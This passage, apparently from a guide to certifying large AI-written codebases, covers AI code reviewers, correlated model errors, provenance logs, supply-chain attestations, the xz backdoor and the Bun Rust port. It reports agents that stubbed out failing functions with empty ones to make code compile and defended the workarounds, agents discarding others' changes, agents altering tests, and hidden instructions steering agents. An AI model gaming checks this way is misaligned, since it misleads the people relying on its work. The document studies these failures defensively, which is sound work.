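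An honest agent is unlikely to stumble on such a bug, and defects in specifications and connecting code are much more likely to cause trouble. But agents that change correct answers to satisfy a faulty test might also exploit a known flaw in a checker. A team should run the latest version of the checker on a machine the agents can't alter, and use a second checker for the most important proofs. After either checker is fixed, the team should recheck all its old proofs.

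## Using AI models as reviewers

Agents can prove a few critical parts of the million-line program correct, and people can carefully read perhaps a hundredth of it, but AI models can read all of it. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the guide to the company's AI reviewer, gives 20 minutes as the average review time. If a team split the program into 2,500 pieces of 400 lines and each took that long to review, running 100 reviews at a time would take about eight hours. The person signing off has to know what share of the defects such a review finds, and the case for ending human review depends on the same figure.

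### Setting up the review

A language model works from its context, which is its instructions plus everything it has read or written in the session. An agent that reviews its own work in the same session still has its earlier arguments for why the code is right in its context. The team should therefore start a new session without those arguments and tell the reviewer to look for faults.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) found in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the repository and run code as well as read the diff. Some teams show the AI reviewer only the diff, which is fast, but a diff may show that a function can now return an empty list without showing the distant code that assumes the list has an entry. The reviewer also needs the specification to recognise a misread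 requirement.

Several reviewers usually work in parallel. In Anthropic's product, each agent looks for a different class of problem, and a further step checks every suspected problem against what the code does. If two reviewers give conflicting results, a third model can check which is right, preferably by running code. For example, if one reviewer flags a possible crash when the billing program bills a customer twice in a day, the third can write a test that does this and run it.

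An agent called a fixer then repairs the confirmed problems. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) reports that on the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, this often happens before the author gets back to the pull request. In an experiment described in Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), most tasks came out no worse, but in one the fixer changed more than the reviewer's comment called for and broke working code. Imbue concluded that longer, more detailed comments encourage this. A team can tell the fixer to change only what the finding concerns, then rerun the tests and have a fresh reviewer check the fix.

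The process also needs a limit on the number of review rounds. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the software blogger paddo (2026) describes a pull request to Claude Code that went through more than 50 rounds overnight. The reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to rethink the change.

Finally, a person inspects the findings. The inspection should include a random sample of the findings the AI verifiers rejected, because otherwise no one would see a real defect that the verifiers dismissed.

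### How much thinking a reviewer needs

Trębacz and colleagues trained OpenAI's reviewer to raise few false alarms, even at the price of missing some defects, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They wanted the reviewer to make the comments with the highest value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose checking a comment takes 15 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15. A comment that could save 20 minutes is then worth making only if it is at least 86% likely to be right. If it could save 50 hours, a 1% chance is enough. Someone certifying a release should therefore ask an AI reviewer to report every possible serious defect, even unlikely ones. OpenAI's reviewer accepts such instructions, but its default settings suit developers who want few interruptions.

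The same team studied how detection depends on the inference budget, which is how much computing the model may use to think before it answers. They collected problems that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then ran GPT-5.1-Codex on the same code with different budgets. It found a large share of the known serious problems even with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. Larger budgets mostly reduced false alarms.

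The reviewer did worse on code written by Codex than on human-written code at every thinking budget, and its results on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. That is a reason not to cut the budget when reviewing a million lines of agent-written code.

The study included only problems that people already knew about, a serious limit that Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose some code has 100 defects, an earlier reviewer found 40 of them, and a new reviewer finds 36 of those 40. The measured detection rate would be 90%, but the true rate could be from 36% to 96%, depending on how many of the other 60 defects the new reviewer finds.

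In daily use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar enough to suggest that the reviewer still works on the model's own code. But authors can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one, and neither rate measures what the reviewer missed. OpenAI warns teams against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

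### Claude reviewing Claude Code

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Osmani and Lunt, 2026) gives a more recent account. Claude now writes about 90% of the team's product, and machines do most of the reading. Before the author opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context. On every pull request, agents then look for bugs in parallel and other agents vote on each finding. A separate security review also runs, and an open finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to some code, such as billing, always need human approval.

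From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled and the share the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but if merges had doubled and the share had fallen by 40%, the number of reversals would still have risen by a fifth. Most defects also don't lead to reversals, as the .NET record showed, and the process has too many layers for us to tell from these figures what the AI reviewers contribute.

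Anthropic doesn't present its review process as finished. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic names a control it does not yet have, and that one reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Anthropic ends by asking readers what it got wrong, and paddo answers that every reviewer in the process is Claude.

paddo has some evidence that this matters. The blogger's logs contain 51 reviews in which a second model (Codex, Grok or Gemini) examined a change that Claude had already reviewed, sometimes the same change more than once. In 45 of these reviews the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes. One bug counted a refund twice if the payment service was slow to reply. Another let one user read another user's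 files. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

The numbers are rough, as paddo says. Twelve of the 29 serious cases came from a single pull request, and some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. Claude also judged which findings were real, so the count would leave out any real defect it wrongly rejected. Still, one extra command can find a refund bug, which is a good reason to run it.

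### Detection rates and false alarms

Companies that run AI reviewers mostly publish figures on how developers react to the comments. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot does more than one in five code reviews on the site and leaves useful comments in 71% of its reviews. GitHub tracks whether developers like a comment and whether they resolve the problem before merging. Copilot leaves no comments in the other 29% of its reviews, and these figures can't show how often it missed a bug in them.

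Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, gathers several measurements of detection and false alarms:

- In one benchmark, the reviewer Greptile found 82% of the bugs and its competitor CodeRabbit found 44%, but Greptile raised more false alarms. Osmani doesn't name the benchmark, so it may come from a company that sells a reviewer.
- In an independent benchmark from early 2026, about 49% of CodeRabbit's findings were right.
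- Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings as wrong. An engineer who simply ignores a false alarm may not mark it, however.

In the audit of small AI-written functions described earlier, a single AI reading found only 10.7% of the defective functions. Detection rates of 11%, 44% and 82% reflect differences in the bugs as much as differences in the reviewers, so a team can't assume any of them applies to its own program.

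Osmani also describes an engineer who ran four AI reviewers on 146 real pull requests. Of the 617 places they flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one reviewer and none by all four. Osmani reasonably takes this as a reason to run reviewers of different kinds. If the findings were real, such low overlap also suggests, by the capture–recapture method, that many more defects remain. But the overlap would also be low if most findings were false alarms, or if the tools marked the same bug on different lines.

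AI reviewers can find defects that people have missed. For example, agents that studied past bugs in Chrome's V8 engine found dozens of new ones in code that the engine's developers already fuzz. An AI audit is therefore worth running even on widely trusted code. These finds don't provide a detection rate, though, because nobody knows how many defects the audits missed.

### When reviewers miss the same faults

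A team that runs two AI reviewers might hope that each will catch what the other misses. How far this works depends on whether they make the same mistakes. The share of faults that both miss is

share A misses × share of those that B also misses.

Suppose a program has 1,000 faults, and A and B each miss 20% of them.

| | Independent errors | B misses three quarters of what A missed |
|---|---|---|
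| Faults A misses | 200 | 200 |
| Faults B misses too | 40 | 150 |
| Share both miss | 4% | 15% |

Adding reviewer B removes four fifths of the remaining faults in one case and a quarter in the other. Each reviewer finds 80% of the faults in both cases, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

Comparing their findings wouldn't reveal it either. In the second case, A and B each find 800 faults, 750 of them in common, and the capture–recapture estimate of the faults remaining would be about three, when the actual number is 150.

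The classic test of independence is an experiment by Knight and Leveson, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Engineers had proposed making software more reliable by running several versions of a program and taking the majority's answer, which relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write the same program without communicating. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every version passed 200 tests, then ran on a million random inputs.

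*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) confirms that the versions were individually very reliable, but that two or more of them failed on the same input much more often than chance would explain. The students had written the versions separately but from the same document, and they found the same parts of the problem hard.

Programs written by different AI agents also fail together more often than they would by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to 23 models in five agent systems, each writing in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Over a million random inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently.

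Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The program has to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many versions used the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one, whose diameter is just the distance between the outer two points. Different agents made this mistake in different languages, so changing the agent or the language doesn't guarantee different errors.

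Running several versions still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three and counted a failure only if at least two of the three were wrong. On average, a single program failed on 387 of every million inputs and a group on 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting removed only the mistakes that no other program in the group shared.

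These experiments tested programs that agents wrote, but a reviewer judges someone else's program. A model will probably approve a mistake it would have made itself, and studies of exam questions provide some evidence of this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The overlap was larger for models from the same company. It was also larger for more accurate models, even from different companies, so shared errors may not fade as models improve. When one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer right whenever it had made the same mistake.

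A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

The result comes from exam questions, not code, but it suggests a rule for AI review. If one reviewer out of five reports a serious defect, the other four shouldn't be able to dismiss it by vote. A person or an agent should try to make the program fail in the way the reviewer describes. A failing test confirms the defect even if every other model would have made the same mistake.

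A team can also make the reviewers' errors less alike by using models from different companies, as paddo does, and by giving them different work. One reviewer could compare the code with the specification line by line. Another, working from the code alone, could describe what the code does, so that a person can compare the description with the customer's request. These steps don't make the errors independent. On one of paddo's test changes, the models from every company failed.

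### Calibrating a reviewer

A team can measure an AI reviewer's detection rate by planting known faults in copies of the code, as it would for a human reader. It first decides exactly which model, instructions, tools and thinking budget the reviewer will use. It should hide the project's history from the reviewer, because if a fault comes from an old bug report, the history may contain the fix. It should also include clean functions to measure false alarms. If the team plans to use two reviewers, it should test both on the same faults and count the faults both miss.

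Suppose the reviewer finds 160 of 200 planted faults:

| Kind of fault | Planted | Found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small slips, such as a wrong boundary | 100 | 92 | 92% |
| Missing permission checks | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Misread requirements | 50 | 28 | 56% |
| All | 200 | 160 | 80% |

The 95% interval for the overall rate is about 74% to 85%. The reviewer then reads all 50,000 functions of the real program and flags 1,200. People spend ten minutes checking each finding, or 200 hours in total. They confirm 240 defective functions and reject the other 960 as false alarms. So four in five findings are wrong, even though the reviewer wrongly flags only about 2% of the clean functions.

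If the reviewer found 80% of the defective functions, there were about 240 / 0.8 = 300 in total, so about 60 remain after the team repairs the 240. The ends of the interval give estimates of about 42 and 84.

This is one of the few ways to estimate how many defects remain in a program nobody has read. But the estimate relies on the planted faults resembling the real ones in kind and difficulty. If 70% of the agents' actual mistakes were misread requirements, with the rest split evenly between the other two kinds, the detection rate would be about 65% and roughly 130 defective functions would remain. The people checking the findings may also reject a few real defects.

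Humans can test the estimate by auditing a random sample of the functions the reviewer cleared. If only 60 of the 48,800 cleared functions are defective, a sample of 300 will usually contain none. Finding two would suggest the estimate is too low.

A person could then sign this statement: "We planted 200 faults of the three kinds listed here, and this AI reviewer found 160. The same reviewer, with the same instructions and budget, examined every function in the program. People checked all 1,200 findings, and we repaired the 240 defective functions they confirmed." The statement can also include the figure of 60 remaining defective functions, provided it is labelled as an estimate that assumes the planted faults were typical, and not as a bound.

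The 80% figure applies only to the kinds of fault the team planted. If nobody planted a fault that involves two customers acting at the same moment, the figure doesn't measure how often the reviewer finds one. The Claude Code team faces this problem too. According to paddo, it turns each past incident into a test case and accepts a change to the reviewer only if the reviewer's score improves. This is excellent practice, but it favours reviewers that catch the kinds of mistake the team has already made. A detection rate measured on accidental faults is also unreliable for faults that an author has deliberately hidden, because the author may have designed them to get past that reviewer.

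Replacing either the reviewer or the authoring agent can change the measured detection rate. A new reviewer may find more faults overall but miss some that the old one caught. A new authoring agent may make fewer slips, and the detection rate could then fall because a larger share of the remaining defects are misread requirements. A later version of a model may also keep the blind spots of an earlier one. In paddo's tests, GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four runs, and so did its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol. The team should repeat the calibration whenever either model changes, and keep some planted faults that it has never used to tune the reviewer.

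## Keeping records of how the code was made

A team that switches models can recalibrate its AI reviewer for the new code only if it knows which model wrote which functions. The finished code doesn't contain that information, so the team must keep a provenance log, a record of which model, prompt, person, tool and test run produced each piece of code. A more basic reason to keep records is that every test, audit and proof applies to one exact version of the program, and the person signing needs evidence that customers will receive that version.

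### What to record for each change

Suppose an agent translates the shop's refund code from Python to TypeScript. A useful log entry might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | Lines 210–232 of the refund file, with the ID of the commit (a saved change in the repository) |
| Model | Model A, June version, with its thinking budget |
| Instructions | The full prompt and version 12 of the team's translation rules |
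| Files read | The old refund code, the rules and a web page about rounding |
| Tools run | Every command and its output |
| Tests | 84 passed out of 84, with a link to the run |
| Reviewer | Model B, two findings, both fixed |
| Approver | A person's name and what that person examined |

The list of files matters because instructions hidden in one of them may have steered the agent. The last line should distinguish decisions the person made from those an agent made through the person's account. The approval records at Bashi AI did not make this distinction.

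The software that runs the agent should write most of the entry, since every command passes through it. An agent that writes its own entry can leave out a command that went wrong. For the same reason, the test results should come directly from the system that ran the tests.

Such logs have no settled format. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), from the maker of an AI code editor, is a draft format that links code to the model and conversation that produced it. A draft by Birkholz and Heldt (2026) adds a record of the whole session, including messages, tool use and the model's written reasoning. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cursor's format as something to assess, and points out that `git blame`, the usual command for finding who last changed a line, doesn't show whether a person or an AI made the change.

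Some tools already keep such records. For example, agentdiff stores the agent, the model, the line numbers and an excerpt of the prompt for each commit. The excerpt may leave out an instruction that later proves wrong, so the team should also keep the full prompt.

### Making later edits visible

A log is poor evidence if someone can quietly edit it after an incident. Digital signatures help prevent this. To sign a log entry, a program computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if one letter of the entry changes. It then combines the hash with the signer's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly that text.

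Signatures don't reveal a deleted entry, but a chain of hashes does. Each hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where H is the hash function. If someone alters or removes entry 5,000, every later hash changes. An administrator could recompute them all, so someone outside the team should keep a copy of the latest hash. A customer who saved h₂₀₀₀₀ last month can detect any change to the first 20,000 entries. Large public logs arrange the hashes in a tree instead, so that it takes only about 20 hashes to check that a log of a million entries contains a particular one.

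These methods protect false entries as well as true ones. They also can't detect that an entry was never written, so the team should compare the log with the repository and investigate every commit that has no entry.

### From the source code to the shipped file

Customers usually receive a file that a build system made from the source code, and an attacker can tamper with the software between the source and the customer. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders altered the build system so that it added malicious code to each build, and reading the source would not have revealed this. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of industry guidelines, lists this and similar attacks and describes records that would make them harder.

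The records start with signed commits, which tie each change to someone's key. Version 1.2 of SLSA (2025) added requirements for source code. At the highest level, described in SLSA's *Source*, two trusted people must review every change to protected branches. For a million-line change, though, the record would establish only that two people approved it.

A build attestation is a signed statement of which source and build process produced a file. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels. At Level 1, the record exists but is trivial to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At Level 3, the service also keeps the signing key away from the build steps. Teams that use coding agents should aim for Level 3, because an agent that can edit a build script might otherwise get the key.

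Two other projects, in-toto and Sigstore, supply much of the tooling. SLSA explains that in-toto is both a format for attestations and a way to check them. The owner of a software project signs a plan listing the required steps and who may perform each, and a program checks that the files leaving one step are the same files that enter the next. Sigstore makes signing easier by issuing a certificate that lasts about ten minutes and ties a signature to an email address or build job. It records the signature in a public append-only log, so a team can notice if someone signs a release in its name.

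A build is reproducible if the same source and tools always produce exactly the same file. Builders have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps. Two independent machines can then build the program and compare hashes. If an intruder has altered only one of the machines, the hashes will differ.

With these records, someone could sign this statement: "The file we are shipping came from this version of the repository. Two independent machines built it and got identical results. The required tests and reviews ran on this version, and every commit since the project began has a log entry." The statement doesn't cover whether the code is correct. SLSA's guidelines also exclude code quality, and they don't protect customers from a producer who means harm.

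### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a back door in xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include. The back door let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers.

Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to xz for about two years and become a maintainer. Jia Tan hid the malicious code in the public repository, in two test files that looked like ordinary compressed data. The script that extracted the code and added it to the library was only in the release archives, the packaged source files from which Linux distributions build their software.

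| Check | Would it have exposed the back door? |
|---|---|
| Signed commits and releases | No. Jia Tan was a real maintainer with a valid key. |
| A second reviewer for every commit | Probably not. The script wasn't in the repository, and the test files were unreadable. |
| A public log of signatures | No. It would have recorded a genuine signature. |
| An attestation that a trusted service built the archive from the repository | Yes, if distributions had required one. Jia Tan could not have added the script by hand. |
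| Rebuilding the archive from the repository | Yes, if someone had examined the differences. |
| Rebuilding the library from the archive | No. Both copies would have contained the back door. |

Two of the checks would have worked, but only because Jia Tan put the script in the release archive and not in the repository. If it had been in the repository, both checks would have passed, and only a careful reader could have caught it. Release archives often contained generated files that were not in the repository, so an extra script did not look suspicious.

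Jia Tan also left a false explanation in the project's history, writing in the commit message that the two replacement test files were generated from a fixed random seed so that others could reproduce them. Anyone who had asked for the program that generated them would have had good reason to be suspicious. A team should therefore refuse any unreadable file, whether from a person or an agent, unless a script in the repository can recreate it.

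### Finding every function with the same fault

When faults share a cause, records can reduce risk by showing reviewers where to look. Suppose the team discovers that the June version of model A often leaves out permission checks. A text search can't find the missing checks, but the log lists 9,000 functions that this version wrote, 600 of which answer customers' requests. At 400 lines an hour, a person can read those 600 in 30 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for the whole program.

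The same search works for a faulty translation rule. If version 12 of the rules required agents to replace Python's `round` with `Math.round`, the team can list every function translated under that version. A search for `Math.round` would work nearly as well here, so the log is most useful for mistakes that leave no distinctive text in the code.

Missing log entries make the list incomplete. If the log covers only 90% of the functions and the gaps are random, the June version probably wrote about 67 more functions that answer customers' requests. The team should add every function of unknown origin to the list, or at least those in sensitive code. Reformatting can also hide a function's origin by making one commit the latest to touch every line, so the team has to trace each function back past such commits.

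### Marking AI-written code

The Linux kernel's developers tried a much simpler record, asking contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line to the commit message naming the AI tool and model version. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled on the developers' mailing list that the line was meant to help developers find the affected commits if a model turned out to be prone to certain security faults or a copyright case went against it. He would not guess whether either use would ever prove valuable.

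Few contributors complied. Corbet counted 706 tagged commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. For Linux 7.3, Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) relays a count of 1,884 out of 18,533, or about 10%. Nobody knows how many commits should have had the tag. One maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors use language models, though presumably not for every change. If half of the commits in Linux 7.3 had AI help, only about a fifth of those had the tag.

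Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that many contributors didn't know about the disclosure rule and others deliberately ignored it. Linux Stans adds that some feared a backlash. Corbet's message accompanying *coding-assistants* (2026), a July proposal to replace the model's name in the tag with "LLM", reports that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting patches. The proposed change would have made it impossible to use the tag to trace a faulty model.

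Even an accurate tag didn't help reviewers much. David Hildenbrand (2026), another kernel developer, complained that a tag did not show how the contributor had used the model, and that a patch without one might still be AI-written. One developer suggested listing what the model was used for, such as design, code or tests, which seems more helpful to a reviewer than the name of the tool.

In October the Linux kernel's leading maintainers agreed to drop the tag, and by early November the kernel documentation no longer had a section on attribution. It kept the rule on human review, and it also requires AI assistants that fix bugs to say if they could not build or test the fix. That is a good rule for any team, because a reviewer can act on a missing test immediately.

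The kernel's experience is a strong argument against relying on contributors to report their own AI use, but a weaker one against automatic logs. The kernel accepts patches from thousands of people who use their own tools, while a company can run its agents through one system and reject any commit without a log entry. Even then, code that a developer pastes in from a chatbot will look like the developer's own.

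### Using a log too large to read

A log can preserve a model's explanation of a change without showing that the explanation is true. In the experiments with faulty tests described earlier, most of the cheating attempts ended without a clear explanation. The recorded commands and file changes are much better evidence than the model's account of its reasons.

Nobody can check the log by repeating the work, because a model may write different code from the same prompt, whereas a reproducible build gives the same file every time. Evidence about how a prompt became source code therefore depends on the system that wrote the log, and agents should have no permission to change that system.

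Logs can also be far longer than the code. If the agents generated 50 lines of log for every line of the million-line program, a person would need 125,000 hours to read the whole log. Reviewers do better to search the log for specific events, such as changes to existing tests, commands that contacted outside servers and merges that no person approved.

The team can measure the log's accuracy by checking a random sample of entries against other evidence. For each of 300 entries, it could compare the listed changes with the repository, rerun the tests and ask the approver what they examined. If all 300 pass, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the log's entries are wrong in ways these checks can detect.

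A full log will probably contain passwords and customer data from files the agents read. The team should remove passwords before storing an entry and restrict who can read the rest. It can publish only the hashes, so outsiders can detect later changes without seeing the contents.

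## What happened in large AI migrations

Most published evidence about AI-written code at this scale comes from migrations, which move an existing program to a new language, library or data format. Migrations suit agents because the old program shows what the new one should do. Bun's port to Rust is the best-documented large migration, partly because Sumner published some of the mistakes his checks missed.

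### How agents ported Bun

Before the port, Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must write the code that releases memory. Bun also runs JavaScript, which releases memory automatically, and mixing the two approaches kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Sumner estimated that three engineers would need a year to rewrite the program by hand, so he tried a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. His employer, Anthropic, makes Claude and had bought Bun in December 2025.

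Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude wrote up the result as a porting guide. Agents then traced every data field in the program, worked out which part of the code should own its memory and for how long, and recorded the answers in a table for later agents to look up. The table had 2,253 rows, according to *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026), an analysis of the port that relied on AI agents for much of its research. Sumner read through the guide and the table himself.

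He tried the guide on three of the 1,448 Zig files before using it on the rest. Anthropic describes an addition to this trial in which one agent translated three files using the guide, another translated three as an experienced Rust engineer would, and a third turned the differences into new rules. This exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through the whole program.

The full translation used about 64 agents at a time. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the change but none of the first agent's reasoning, and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong. They caught some bugs in code that compiled and looked plausible. In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection after a short delay, but Rust would have freed the connection's memory immediately.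 The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time.

When a mistake kept coming back, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code himself. Two minutes into the first full run, agents were disrupting one another's work with commands that set aside or discarded changes in the shared repository, so he banned those commands. When he later asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and reports that the problem went away within a few hours.

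After the agents finished translating the code, they had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors before the program would start. In the first automated test run, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after every test had passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. At Anthropic's list prices, the work before the merge cost about $165,000.

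### What the tests and Sumner covered

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and run the finished program from outside, so the same tests work on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, they made 1,386,826 checks in 60,624 tests. The count of checks includes every time a check runs, so one check inside a loop can count thousands of times. Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running and reports that none were skipped or deleted in the port.

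The port did change 28 test files. When a commenter on the forum Hacker News suggested that its test failures had been resolved by editing the tests, Jarred Sumner replied that no existing test had lost a check. Most of the 1,312 added lines were new tests. Five of the new tests were disabled because they were for bugs in the port that he had not yet fixed.

Sumner had also changed one kind of test, which gives Bun a settings file with 25,000 levels of nested brackets and expects an error message instead of a crash. The Rust version uses less memory per level and could read the whole file without an error, so he raised the depth to 200,000. michaellady sees changes like this as a sign that the team was fitting the tests to the new program. Sumner's explanation is convincing here, since nobody needs Bun to fail at exactly 25,000 levels, but a person signing off should not have to take the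 author's word for it. The port added or removed 1,453 lines in the test files, which a reviewer could read in less than four hours at 400 lines an hour.

Some platforms passed every test, failed again on a later build, and then passed on the final one. New commits or unreliable tests could explain this. Running the suite several more times on the final version would show which.

Sumner spent most of the eleven days watching the agents' output. He checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two languages and enforcing the guide, and he read a lot of the code with the Zig and Rust versions side by side. The port kept the structure of the original, which must have made the Rust much easier to read than unfamiliar code. But he doesn't say how many lines he read, and he chose which code to read, so his reading can't support an estimate for the rest. michaellady found no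 approving review by another person.

On this evidence, he could have signed a limited statement: "The merged version passed the full test suite on six platforms. The suite contains the old program's tests with the changes listed here. Five tests for known bugs are switched off."

### Three regressions, line by line

By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, and the team had fixed them all. The ones he describes are small mistakes that show how a fault can get past a compiler, two reviewers and a million checks.

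One of them broke hot reloading, the feature that updates a web page as soon as the developer saves a file. In simplified form, this line adds a file to the list that hot reloading uses and checks that the file landed in the expected position:

```
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == position)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insertStale(file) == position)
```

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so its argument is evaluated in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` runs only in debug builds, which developers use while testing. The release build drops the whole line, including the code that adds the file, so hot reloading failed in some projects that use React.

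The Rust line is valid, so the compiler accepted it, and a reviewer comparing the two versions would see the same names in the same order. Debug builds worked. A test could have caught the fault only by running a release build on the right kind of React project and then changing a file. But someone who knows about the difference can easily search the port for `debug_assert!` and check whether any match does more than compare values. A rule in the porting guide could have prevented the mistake throughout the port.

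The crash on two-byte text with an odd number of bytes came from a single library call. The old program had ignored the last byte:

```
Before the port:  5 bytes -> 2 characters
After the port:   5 bytes -> the program stops
```

A helper function in Bun's Zig code divided a byte length by two and rounded down. The port replaced it with a Rust library function that halts the program if the length is odd. The two functions give the same answer for every undamaged file, and the line that calls the Rust function doesn't show how it handles a damaged one. The team restored the old behaviour by removing the odd byte before calling the function.

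The regression with long file names came from a number that an agent never filled in. Bun keeps these names in a main list and, when that is full, in overflow blocks:

```
Zig:   block size = 2048
Rust:  block size = 64     (temporary stand-in)
```

Sumner's figures fit a main list of 8,192 names plus 4,095 overflow blocks. With 2,048 names per block, the total is about 8.4 million:

8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752.

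With 64 names per block, the limit is only 270,272 long names, and some real projects have more. Reaching the limit also triggered an old off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Zig's release builds for macOS and Linux would have written past the end of the list, whereas Rust stopped the program.

Hardly any test would create 270,000 file names, but a comment beside the number marked it as a placeholder until a later phase of the port. A text search for unfinished work could have found that comment before the merge.

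The agents left many such notes in the port. Three weeks after the merge, the team cleared a list of 2,327 (Sumner 2026, *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog*). Some were out of date, some described finished work that nobody had verified, and some pointed to real bugs, mostly small. Since the notes in effect marked doubtful code, clearing them is an easy condition to set before anyone signs off.

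### Undefined behaviour

Rust's compiler relies on certain rules about memory. If code breaks one of them, the result is undefined behaviour, which means the program may do anything, including work correctly for years. Safe Rust code should never be able to cause it.

The day after the merge, someone opened an issue on Bun's repository reporting that safe code in the Rust port could cause undefined behaviour. The example was a function that stored the location of a piece of text without copying the text. An unsafe line inside the function made the compiler treat the text as if it would exist forever. If the caller released the text, reading it later could return whatever then occupied that memory. Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and reports undefined behaviour, flagged the mistake immediately.

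The example proved that the function was open to misuse, but not that Bun ever misused it. The team responded by marking the function as unsafe and documenting the condition that callers must meet. About 70 places in the code called it, so redesigning it would have taken much longer. People or agents now have to check the condition, since the compiler doesn't. By July, Bun's automated checks were running Miri on a growing part of the code.

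The team's agents had found a subtler kind of undefined behaviour before the merge. Rust allows one piece of code to have exclusive access to some data, and the compiler assumes that nothing else will change the data in the meantime. In Bun, code with exclusive access sometimes called a user's JavaScript, which could change the same data, so the compiled program might keep using an old value. michaellady reports that agents listed 277 suspicious places, that 73 remained after a review, and that reading the machine instructions confirmed 23 real errors. The team fixed 22 of them and changed the tool that generates much of this code so that it avoids the pattern.

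michaellady says that the remaining error was still in the merged version. That analysis has had mistakes of its own, since an earlier edition wrongly said that the team had never changed the code generator. But the account of the search is detailed, and it suggests that ordinary tests had not been enough to find these errors. Few teams would have gone as far as reading machine instructions.

Just before the merge, the team deleted the notes from this search, along with an audit that listed 26 differences in behaviour between the Zig and Rust versions, four of them serious. michaellady recovered the notes from the repository's history, but a reviewer who looked only at the final code would not have seen them. It would have been better to keep the list and mark each item as fixed or open.

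The unsafe blocks hold about 4% of the port's code. Most are a single line, often a call to a library written in C. In a May audit, Bun estimated that about 9,300 of the 13,365 blocks could become safe code and that about 4,000 would have to stay. Judging unsafe blocks is slow because whether an unsafe line is correct often depends on code elsewhere.

Security reviews found more problems. michaellady describes one set of changes after the merge that covered 36 security findings. The team dropped three of the automatic fixes because two introduced new memory errors and the third did not fix the vulnerability. By July, the team had completed 11 rounds of AI security review. Sumner doesn't give the total number of findings, and some of the problems may have been in the old program too.

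### Could the old tests vouch for the new code?

Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project, raised the most important objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). Bun's tests had missed many bugs in the old version, so he argued that there was no reason to trust them to check a million new lines that nobody had reviewed. Kelley has an interest in defending Zig and is on bad terms with Sumner, but his argument doesn't depend on either.

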